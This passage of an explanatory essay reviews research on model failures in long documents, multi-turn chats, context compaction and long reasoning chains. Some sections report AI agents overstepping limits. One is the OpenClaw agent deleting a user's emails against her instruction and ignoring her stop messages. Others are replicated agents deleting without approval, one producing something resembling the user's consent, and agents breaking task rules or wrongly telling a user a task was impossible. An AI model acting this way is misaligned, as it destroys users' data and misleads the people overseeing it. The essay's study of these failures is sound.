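Roig ran the tests around Christmas 2025 and included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Newer models appear to lose less, though the best evidence comes from a different set of questions.

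### Where the evidence lies

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) examines why some questions about long texts are harder than others when the texts are equally long. It defines three measures, all based on the evidence, meaning the passages that support the answer. Let *L* be the length of the text in tokens, *S* the number of tokens of evidence, and *H* the number of tokens from the first token of evidence through the last.

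**evidence scope = *S* / *L***

**evidence dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)**

Scope is the share of the text that the answer depends on. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if the evidence is in one block and 1 if the evidence stretches from the first token to the last.

The third measure, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. Looking up two facts has a depth of one, because neither lookup depends on the other, and then comparing the facts raises the depth to two.

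In the lawyer's question about the notice period, the original clause on page 40 occupies tokens 26,001 to 26,300, and the amendment on page 280 occupies tokens 186,001 to 186,200. *S* is 500, so the scope is 500 / 200,000, or 0.25%. *H* is 160,200, so the dispersion is 159,700 / 199,500, or 0.80. The depth is two, since the model has to look up both passages and then apply the amendment to the clause. If the amendment came 400 tokens after the clause, the scope and depth would stay the same, but the dispersion would drop to 0.002.

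Dispersion doesn't measure how the evidence is arranged between the first piece and the last. Two clauses, one on the first page and one on the last, have about the same dispersion as thirty clauses spread evenly through the file. Scope captures some of that difference.

Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The median scope was 0.66%. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, three times on each question. They used a regression to estimate how each measure related to the score, controlling for the other measures, the question's source and the model.

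Scores tended to be lower on questions with greater scope, depth or dispersion, even at a given length. Within the same source, scores were 2.1 points lower at the 75th percentile of scope than at the 25th. The same comparison gave a difference of 1.6 points for depth, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for length. The one exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did slightly better on questions with greater scope.

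Length also mattered more when the evidence was spread out. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered the score by 1.1 points when dispersion was low and by 2.0 when it was high. According to the abstract, performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed, which is strong wording for a two-point drop. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimated score rose by 0.6 points with length when dispersion was low and fell by 0.9 when it was high. Scope showed a similar pattern, but the result for depth was inconclusive.

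These figures are far smaller than Roig's or Du's. The models are newer, but the comparison is also narrower. Every text had at least 32,000 tokens, so the study doesn't compare a two-page letter with a 300-page file. The questions also had answers in the text, so the study doesn't show whether newer models fabricate less when the answer is missing.

Several moderate difficulties could add up. Questions above the median on all three measures, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below the average for their source and model. Questions extreme on one measure and not above the median on the others scored 2.8 points below average. The first group had only 164 questions, and the margins of error overlap.

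The analysis can't show that dispersion causes the loss, because questions with dispersed evidence may be harder for some other reason, such as vaguer wording. The measurements are also imperfect. Language models marked much of the evidence and worked out the reasoning steps, and two of them agreed on the depth of only 66% of the questions. To test for causation, researchers would have to keep the question and evidence the same and change only the text around them.

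## Conversations of many turns

So far the lawyer has put each request in a single message, but people often start with a rough request and add details as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window gave all of it only 34% of the time. The paper's own study measured what happens when the rest arrives later.

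### One instruction in pieces

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests and split each into "shards", short messages that together hold the same information. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Four more shards give his opponent, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

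GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, reworded to fit the conversation. Nobody told the tested model that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so a model could make several attempts and needed only one success.

In two control conditions, the model got everything in one message, either as the original instruction or as a list of the shards. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original, so information dropped or reworded in the splitting explains little of the loss.

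The study covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 600 instructions. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Ten runs per instruction produced over 200,000 conversations. When the instruction arrived in pieces, 87 of the 88 average scores fell.

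The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, the caption of the first figure gives 35%, and the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points or 28% in relative terms. Only the 39% matches the published scores. It comes from dividing each model's score when the instruction is given in pieces by its score on the full instruction, task by task, and averaging the results. Averaging the raw scores first gives a fall from 67 to 40, a relative drop of 40%. Neither method produces 35%, which may be left over from an earlier set of results.

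The drop doesn't grow steadily with the number of messages. When Laban and colleagues cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two pieces, and more pieces made little difference. The kind of task matters more. Neither model lost quality when translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, because a new sentence hardly affects the translation of the earlier ones. Similarly, a lawyer is at less risk when sending contracts one by one for separate summaries than when adding conditions to a draft notice, since each condition may change the whole draft.

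### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at everything or that its results have become more erratic. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten scores for each instruction, then averaged them over all the instructions:

**aptitude = 90th percentile**

**unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile**

Aptitude is a model's performance on a good run, and unreliability is the gap in performance between a good run and a bad one. The table adapts an example from the paper, with ten instructions and ten runs of each.

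| Case | Successful runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 9 instructions always solved, 1 never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| In pieces, lower aptitude | 6 always solved, 4 never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, lower reliability | 3 solved in 6 runs, 6 in 7 runs, 1 never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the last row. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

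The aptitude figure overstates how well the model usually does, though. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those an instruction that the model solves in only two of ten runs still has an aptitude of 100. High aptitude therefore means that the model can sometimes do the task, and a user who gets one run may still see it fail.

Developers can reduce randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. When GPT-4o's temperature was set to zero, its unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. When the instructions came in pieces, unreliability stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Even at that setting, a model can reply differently to the same input, and one different word in an early reply can change everything after it.

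### How an early guess spreads

Laban and colleagues propose a chain of causes. When the first message leaves things out, the model responds with a complete answer based on assumptions instead of a clarifying question. That answer stays in the conversation, and when the user adds a detail, the model patches the old answer instead of starting again.

Suppose the model has calculated that Jay needs 3 hours to make 60 snowballs, and a later message adds that 8 melt every hour. The model may add 1.2 hours to replace the 24 that melt in the first 3 hours, and answer 4.2 hours. But more snowballs melt during those 1.2 hours. Recalculating from the start gives a net gain of 12 snowballs an hour, so Jay needs 5 hours.

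The conversations fit this account. In coding and maths, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. Answers also got longer with each attempt. Even among correct Python programs, those written from instructions given in pieces were 27% longer than those written from full instructions, perhaps because they still contained parts of earlier drafts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer.

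But these are correlations, and an instruction that leads a model to answer early may also be harder in some other way. Testing the explanation requires changing what the model has already written.

### Removing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with five models on the same six tasks. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final reply again.

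All five models scored lower when they received the instructions in pieces, with losses ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. Removing the old replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7, or about a seventh of the average loss.

The effect varied by task. Scores rose by 22 points for calling software tools but fell by 13 for writing Python functions, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program contains useful work as well as mistakes. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

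Some of those results would have flipped anyway, because a second run often gives a different answer. Li and colleagues checked this with 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly. Removing the replies gave scores 36 points higher than rerunning the last turn with the replies left in. In a separate comparison, replacing each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same length worked as well as replacing it with a single "Acknowledged", so the shorter history doesn't explain the improvement.

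They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. This percentage is somewhat inflated because each conversation had about six chances to improve. When the researchers repeated 60 of the largest effects, only 43 were in the same direction in all three runs.

Earlier replies can therefore cause failures, and do a lot of damage on some tasks. But most of the average loss remains after they are removed, so there must be a second cause.

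### The case for mismatched intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. (This is a different group from the one behind *Lost in the Middle*.) They argue that the model doesn't lack the ability, because it can do the same task when the request is clear. The early guess isn't a blunder either, because developers train models to be helpful and many users would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions.

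A user's next message may not show whether they accept the assumptions in the model's last answer. Suppose the lawyer asks for a termination notice, gets a draft that assumes a thirty-day notice period, and replies only "the supplier is in Germany". The lawyer may accept the thirty days, dislike them, or not have read that far. A model that treats silence as approval will keep them. Different users mean different things by the same words, so a more capable model would only get better at guessing what a typical user means.

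Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over everything the user might want:

**P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)**

The first factor is how well the model carries out a request, and the second is how well it works out what the user is requesting. Carrying out a request well doesn't help if the model has misunderstood what the user wants.

On the four pass-or-fail tasks, they report that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when instructions came in pieces, although the four task scores behind the first figure average 91%. They added a "mediator", a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. This raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini only to 56.5%, which suggests forgetting wasn't the main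 problem.

Their theoretical argument, that the conversation lacks information the model needs, is too strong. By the last turn the simulated user has supplied every detail, and Laban's models did well when given those same details in a list. It may still be unclear which of the model's assumptions the user has accepted. This weaker version of the argument is plausible, but it depends on the model's earlier replies, so it overlaps with the explanation it is meant to replace.

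The mediator doesn't settle the matter either. One of its published rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses, and the assistant gets the rewritten request without the old conversation. Removing the assistant's earlier replies would help just as much if they had been misleading it.

### Separating the two explanations

If the intent account is the whole explanation, restating the full request at the end of the conversation should remove the loss, even with the model's old replies left in place. Laban and colleagues tried this on the four pass-or-fail tasks. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when given the same request as a list in a fresh conversation. Restating the request recovered 55% of the gap for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and it also gave both models an extra attempt.

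Li and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing the model's replies and keeping the user's scattered messages. This recovered about a seventh of the loss, though they used other models and two additional tasks. Unclear intent looks like the larger cause on average, but neither explanation is enough alone. A more direct test would place the mediator's rewritten request at the end of the old conversation and compare the result with that of the same request in a new conversation.

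In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied conversations in which users add details, revise them or switch to a related task. After each turn on maths problems, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two added details and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches of task. Its final answers were correct 97%, 96.5% and 87% of the time, respectively, so misunderstanding the request may account for many of its errors.

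On database queries, GPT 5.5 scored 80% with a single message and 65% after two switches of task. Giving it a correct statement of the current request at every turn raised the second score to 75%. Two thirds of the loss therefore came from failing to track the request, and the other third remained even when the request was stated correctly.

### Requests that change

In their main experiment, Tack and colleagues included two added details, two revisions and two switches in each conversation. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on search questions and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Some other models scored zero on the repairs. GPT 5.1, for example, kept using up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, which a user would notice.

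When the simulated user only added details, GPT 5.5's score on the maths problems fell only from 99% to 96%. But GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on maths in Liu's version of the test, so newer models have not all overcome the problem Laban and colleagues found. Tack's simulated user added fewer pieces of information and announced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have made the changes easier to follow.

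### Code that stops working

Programmers often ask for a piece of code and then for a series of changes to it. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 small programming tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes, such as rejecting invalid input or storing earlier results for speed. After every turn, they reran the tests for the original task.

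In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, behaviour that had worked stopped working. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. For five of the six models, the largest drop came at the second or third turn, when the user asked for input checks or support for more kinds of input.

Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. New code conflicted with earlier requirements in 55.7% of them, and the model lost track of earlier context in 21.1%. In the most common type of failure, a new check rejected input that the program was supposed to accept. A user who asks for a check and tests it on bad input will see it work, and may not think to retest the good input.

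These percentages don't isolate the effect of conversation, because the eighth version of a program has to do more than the first and the experiment never gave a model all eight requirements at once. The six models are also old by late 2026, but the remedy will probably still be useful after the figures are out of date. When software reran the original tests after each turn and asked for one new attempt if the results had worsened, DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 75.8% to 87.9%.

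### Searching as the conversation goes on

A product that retrieves passages at every turn can also search badly. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models and seven retrieval methods on 750 questions that each required several facts. They scored each answer by how closely its words matched the reference answer. When the question came in pieces and the software searched with all the user's messages so far, scores fell by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. When it searched with only the latest message, they fell by 16.3%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude hardly fell.

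But most of that 11.7% drop came from rewording the question, not from spreading it over several turns. Putting the pieces in a single message lowered scores by about 5.8 points, averaged over the seven methods, because the reworded question made for worse searches. Spreading the pieces over several turns then raised scores slightly, because the extra chances to search outweighed the difficulty of working across turns. Keyword search lost 11.7 points to the rewording and regained 5.2 from the extra turns.

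Handa and Azad also compared cases in which the software had found all the necessary passages both ways. Answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower, which they attribute to the model's failure to combine evidence from different turns. But the model may simply not have had all the evidence. By their formula, its input at each turn contains the earlier messages and the newest search results, but no passages from previous searches. At turn four, the model could lack a passage that the software had found at turn two, unless it had mentioned the contents in an earlier reply.

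### Drift in tone, instructions and safety

The experiments above last for a handful of messages and end with an answer that someone can score. In a chat of a hundred messages, the change may be more gradual. Suppose the lawyer asks at the start for plain English, and the model later slips into legal jargon. The chat then contains several recent replies with jargon and only one old request for plain English, which could make the next reply worse, though none of these studies measured tone.

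Some evidence suggests that models neglect the middle of a conversation. In Laban's summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. A model might neglect an instruction from the second turn in the same way, or lose it altogether if the harness replaces the early messages with a summary.

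The clearest public statement about safety in long conversations is OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI published no failure rates and didn't say how long a conversation had to be before its safeguards weakened.

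A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company further trained ChatGPT to recognize danger that emerges gradually. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remains, since a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced short safety notes that carry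 over from one chat to another, because the warning signs may be in an earlier chat.

### Why the user has no baseline

Researchers can compare a conversation with the same request made in a single message, but the lawyer sees only the conversation. If the finished notice is mediocre, the cause may be a difficult task, poor instructions, or a guess the model made in its first draft. The lawyer can't tell which without seeing the better notice the model would have written from a complete request.

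The lawyer tends to compare each draft with the one before. A draft that includes the latest correction looks like progress, even when it has dropped a condition from the second message or still rests on the wrong assumption. The lawyer also knows what the messages were meant to say, and may read that meaning into a draft that doesn't express it. Gradual drift is even harder to spot, because consecutive replies differ so little.

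Past success is also a poor guide. Good runs remain nearly as good as before, so a user who has had a few has reason to trust the method but can't tell how much the results vary. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking the result to a new chat. The user can then compare the new answer with the old one. But the lawyer should check the consolidated request before using it, because the model may have listed its own thirty-day assumption among the lawyer's instructions.

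## Summarising a session to make room

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that her inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was on.

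Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's posts suggest that the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. If so, no amount of testing there would have revealed the problem.

Reports of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Yue herself attributed the failure to compaction, and confirming this would require the summary that replaced her session. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent after the deletions began.

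### What happens when the window fills

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how several coding agents compact a session. When a session in OpenAI's Codex crosses a token threshold set somewhat below the context window, the harness sends the whole history to the model with a fixed summarisation prompt. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues from there. Google's Gemini CLI works in much the same way. Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, can also clear the results of old tool calls.

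The harness often keeps the full transcript on disk, but summarising it afresh for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning a history of 800,000 tokens into a summary of 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. So agents work from their existing summary, and the next compaction summarises that summary along with whatever has happened since.

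Most summaries are far shorter than that. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summarising shrank sessions of 100,000 tokens by a factor of about 180. Longer sessions didn't get much longer summaries. In one set-up, summaries averaged 672 tokens for 10,000-token sessions and 857 tokens for 100,000-token sessions.

The prompt influences what goes into those few hundred tokens. Under Anthropic's standard prompt, the model writes a summary that should let it continue to make progress on the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." That prompt doesn't mention limits set by the user. The prompt OpenClaw uses, which comes from the open-source coding harness Pi, has a heading for constraints and preferences.

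Even with such a heading, a summary written for continuing a task tends to favour goals over limits. A plausible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that goals are more useful for continuing the task and appear more often in the history. "Find the old newsletters" determines what the agent does next, while "wait for my approval" only rules something out. The goal also appears throughout the history, in searches, lists and progress notes. The limit may appear only once, in the user's first message, because an agent that obeys it by not deleting anything has nothing to record.

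### Two histories with one summary

If a summary leaves out a limit the user set, even a more capable model can't work out that the limit existed. For example, one lawyer might ask an agent to delete the duplicate contracts in a folder, while another asks for a list of the duplicates and tells the agent to delete nothing without approval. Both sessions reach the compaction threshold, and both summaries read "Goal: clear up duplicates. 40 found so far." When each lawyer then types "continue", the agent can't tell from the summary whether it needs approval to delete the contracts.

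The model now has the same input in both sessions. If *C* is the compaction method and *H₁* and *H₂* are the two histories, then

**if *C*(*H₁*) = *C*(*H₂*), then P(delete | *C*(*H₁*), "continue") = P(delete | *C*(*H₂*), "continue")**

If that probability is 30%, the agent wrongly deletes files in 30% of sessions like the second lawyer's and wrongly holds back in 70% of sessions like the first lawyer's. The two error rates add up to 100% for any model. A cautious model can avoid the worse error by always asking before it deletes, but then it will also ask the first lawyer, who has already given permission.

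There are far more possible long sessions than short summaries, so some different sessions must share the same summary. Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a one-way message. The sender knows the session but not the next question, and the receiver has to answer from the message alone. They prove that the shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is as long as the shortest message that achieves the same rate, so known results about communication also apply to compaction. Repeated compaction can only discard more, since each round starts from what the last one left.

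They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, after telling it that the only questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were barely better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size.

Few users need anything like that from a summary. A limit such as "Delete nothing without approval" takes only a few tokens and would fit into any of the summaries described above. The theory shows what follows when a limit is missing, but not that compaction has to remove it. It also assumes that the agent has only the summary. A harness can avoid the problem by storing the limit separately or letting the agent search the old transcript.

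### How often constraints survive

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's case with a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had no technical barrier to deleting emails. The user asked for suggestions and told it not to act until instructed. The harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens using Pi's prompt. A scripted user then sent a message, such as "Keep going", that did not authorise deletion.

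The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, with a different message each time, making 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the constraint.

The constraint survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that lost the constraint (37%). Losing the constraint made deletion much more likely but far from certain. These percentages are rough because the sessions share only 20 summaries.

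When the first message after compaction repeated the constraint, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it generated something resembling the user's approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues built ConPact, a suite of 15 side constraints such as drafting emails without sending them or using metric units. They inserted each constraint into the first user message of 50 long chat sessions, 50 long sessions of work with tools and 50 long sessions of online research. They then used GPT-5.4 to check whether each summary still contained the constraint. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries that the annotator also checked.

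On average, 17% of the constraints survived across eight compaction set-ups, but the results varied widely. Two simple methods, one of which keeps only the last five turns, preserved almost nothing. Four set-ups in which an open model wrote the summary averaged 9%, and two with GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. The table shows the percentage that survived in some of these set-ups, along with results for a separate extractor that Wang and colleagues propose.

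| Method | Work with tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |
| Separate extractor | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.3 |

The sessions for GPT-5.4-mini were about twice as long as the others, at 220,000 tokens, so its lead isn't due to an easier test. The chats may be unfairly hard, though. Wang and colleagues made them by joining more than a hundred conversations, and a model could assume that an instruction in the first had expired by the last. However, the instruction began "For the rest of this session", which counts against that reading.

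They also collected 126 constraints that people had written into real software issues, which coding agents then worked on. None of the methods tested on these constraints kept more than 28.6% of them, though GPT-5.4-mini was not among the methods tested. Even so, a model that had only the summary and a choice between two responses picked the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time, so it might have done much of what these people wanted without being told.

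Whether a constraint survived summarisation depended heavily on its position. When gpt-oss-120b summarised work with tools using Pi's prompt, it kept 36% of the constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. *Lost in the Middle* instead found a dip in the middle. The difference is probably because the request for a summary comes at the very end and models follow nearby instructions more reliably. People tend to set limits in the first message, where the fewest constraints survived. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions.

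Compaction causes only some of the violations. When gpt-oss-120b had the full tool-use history, including the constraint, it picked the compliant response 65% of the time, compared with 46% when the constraint had never been there. It did better when the researchers gave it a summary followed by the constraint, picking the compliant response 98% of the time.

The extractor uses this by having a small model check each user message for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even to an unrelated question. The model adds any it finds to a list, which the harness keeps out of the summarising and appends to the finished summary. Over 90% of constraints survived in all three kinds of session, and the agent's model picked the compliant response 93% to 96% of the time. Adding a request to preserve constraints to Anthropic's prompt was much less effective. In the chats, gpt-oss-120b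 went from 1% to 25%, and another open model from 3% to 38%.

These results leave out instructions that the extractor adds by mistake. The procedure as described also never removes instructions from the list, so "don't delete anything until I approve" could stay there after the user has approved. An agent that keeps asking for permission it already has is annoying but does less damage than one that deletes without permission.

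### Good scores with missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that some agents can go through many compactions without doing poor work, despite how much summaries lose. They gave agents long tasks such as reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models, and varied the number of tokens that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000.

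The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about 1 million tokens, hardly changed between compaction thresholds, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and only 2 at the highest. But the highest threshold was only 38% of the window, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when compaction starts only when the window is nearly full, as in most agents. The results on training language models also varied too much to support a conclusion.

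GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was more sensitive to when compaction started. It scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the same task fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change. A compaction method that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

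In the program-rebuilding task, the first message contained three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and make the new version original. Salle and colleagues checked which of these each summary still contained. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Opus 4.6 were missing 0.5 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. Part of the increase over time may come from the mix of models, because Opus 4.6 compacted less often and so contributed fewer of the late summaries.

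Both findings can hold because the scores depend on what the agent builds. After a compaction, the agent can reopen its files to see what it has done and what remains, but those files don't contain the rules. A summary can therefore omit the rule against using the internet and still keep everything the agent needs for a high score, and a test that only runs the finished program won't detect the omission.

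Agents that broke the rules started before their first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so summaries that left out the rules don't explain the cheating that did occur. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the omissions, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into its summary.

The evidence from real users comes from 44 Claude Code sessions, in which a language model identified 269 constraints set before a compaction. The summaries that followed lost 6% of the constraints on what to build, 36% of those on how to work, and 37% of those on what to leave alone. If a lawyer asks for a table of termination clauses and says not to alter the original files, the summary is more likely to lose the second instruction than the first.

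Overall, the summaries of the coding sessions kept 81% of the constraints, compared with 17% in ConPact. But more than a third of the 269 constraints in the coding sessions concerned what to build, a category ConPact excludes by design. ConPact's constraints were also often unrelated to the surrounding session, and most of its summaries came from small or open models. Its judge counted a constraint as kept only if the summary stated it explicitly, while the judge for the coding sessions also accepted one that was clearly implied. For someone using a leading coding agent, a better estimate is that summaries lose about a third of the instructions on how to work, which is too high a rate for a rule about deleting files. That estimate rests on few sessions.

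### Telling the agent what is missing

Harnesses usually notify the agent after a compaction. Pi introduces the summary as a replacement for the earlier conversation. Claude Code adds that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. These notices go to the model and are separate from any shown to the user, such as Codex's warning that repeated compaction can reduce accuracy.

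Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined whether more information helps. They started from a coding session in which a user wanted to copy text from a terminal without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, decided in its reasoning trace to modify Pi's copy function. After a compaction, it built a workaround instead and told the user the original approach was impossible.

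Woolford and Suzuki replayed the session many times from just before the compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with Pi's standard summary, 12 of 35 with a popular add-on that shortens the history without using a model, and 24 of 35 with Woolford and Suzuki's own tool. Their tool keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, but removes reasoning and tool results. It tells the agent what kinds of material were removed, warns it to check earlier claims, and lets it search the full history.

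The standard summaries left out the plan, and 26 of the 35 also included a flat statement that the agent couldn't modify the copy function. In some runs, the agent later treated this as something it had established itself. A reader of the final report would have found a confident explanation of why the job couldn't be done.

To isolate the effect of the notice, Woolford and Suzuki removed it and left the rest of their tool unchanged. The agent then kept its plan in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. They acknowledge that the test could have detected only a large effect. The notice seemed to change what the agent looked for. With it, 8 of 37 searches of the old history were about earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of the 37 searches without it. Six of those 8 searches recovered the plan.

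That difference could help explain why saving the full history to a file didn't help in Salle and colleagues' experiments, since an agent with no reason to open a transcript gets little use from it. However, Woolford and Suzuki studied a single session and were testing their own tool. They repeated the comparison with GPT-6.1 Terra, using a version of the tool that couldn't recover reasoning. The agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 with Pi's summary. This makes the advantage of the tool as a whole more credible, but adds no evidence about the notice's effect.

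The session also involved a lost plan, which an agent can rediscover by studying the code again, but Yue's instruction not to act existed only in her message. An agent told that "some earlier messages are missing" would have to think to check for such an instruction before deleting anything. Woolford and Suzuki didn't test whether a notice prompts an agent to do this.

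## Long chains of reasoning

Suppose the lawyer asks what the client would owe if it ended 100 supplier contracts today. The model has to find the termination fee in each contract and add it to a running total. A mistake at any step makes the final figure wrong.

### The arithmetic of many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then

**P(all *n* steps right) = *pⁿ***

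At 99% per step, the model gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps, *H*, that a model can complete with a success rate of *s*:

**_H_ ≈ ln *s* / ln *p***

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show a difference of less than one point between two such models, although one can complete ten times as many steps as the other at the same success rate. Errors can also compound this way when a model repeatedly edits the same document.

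The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout and that the model never corrects a mistake. If a model with 99% accuracy on each step repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But if checking also turns 0.5% of its correct steps into wrong ones, the chance is only 55%.

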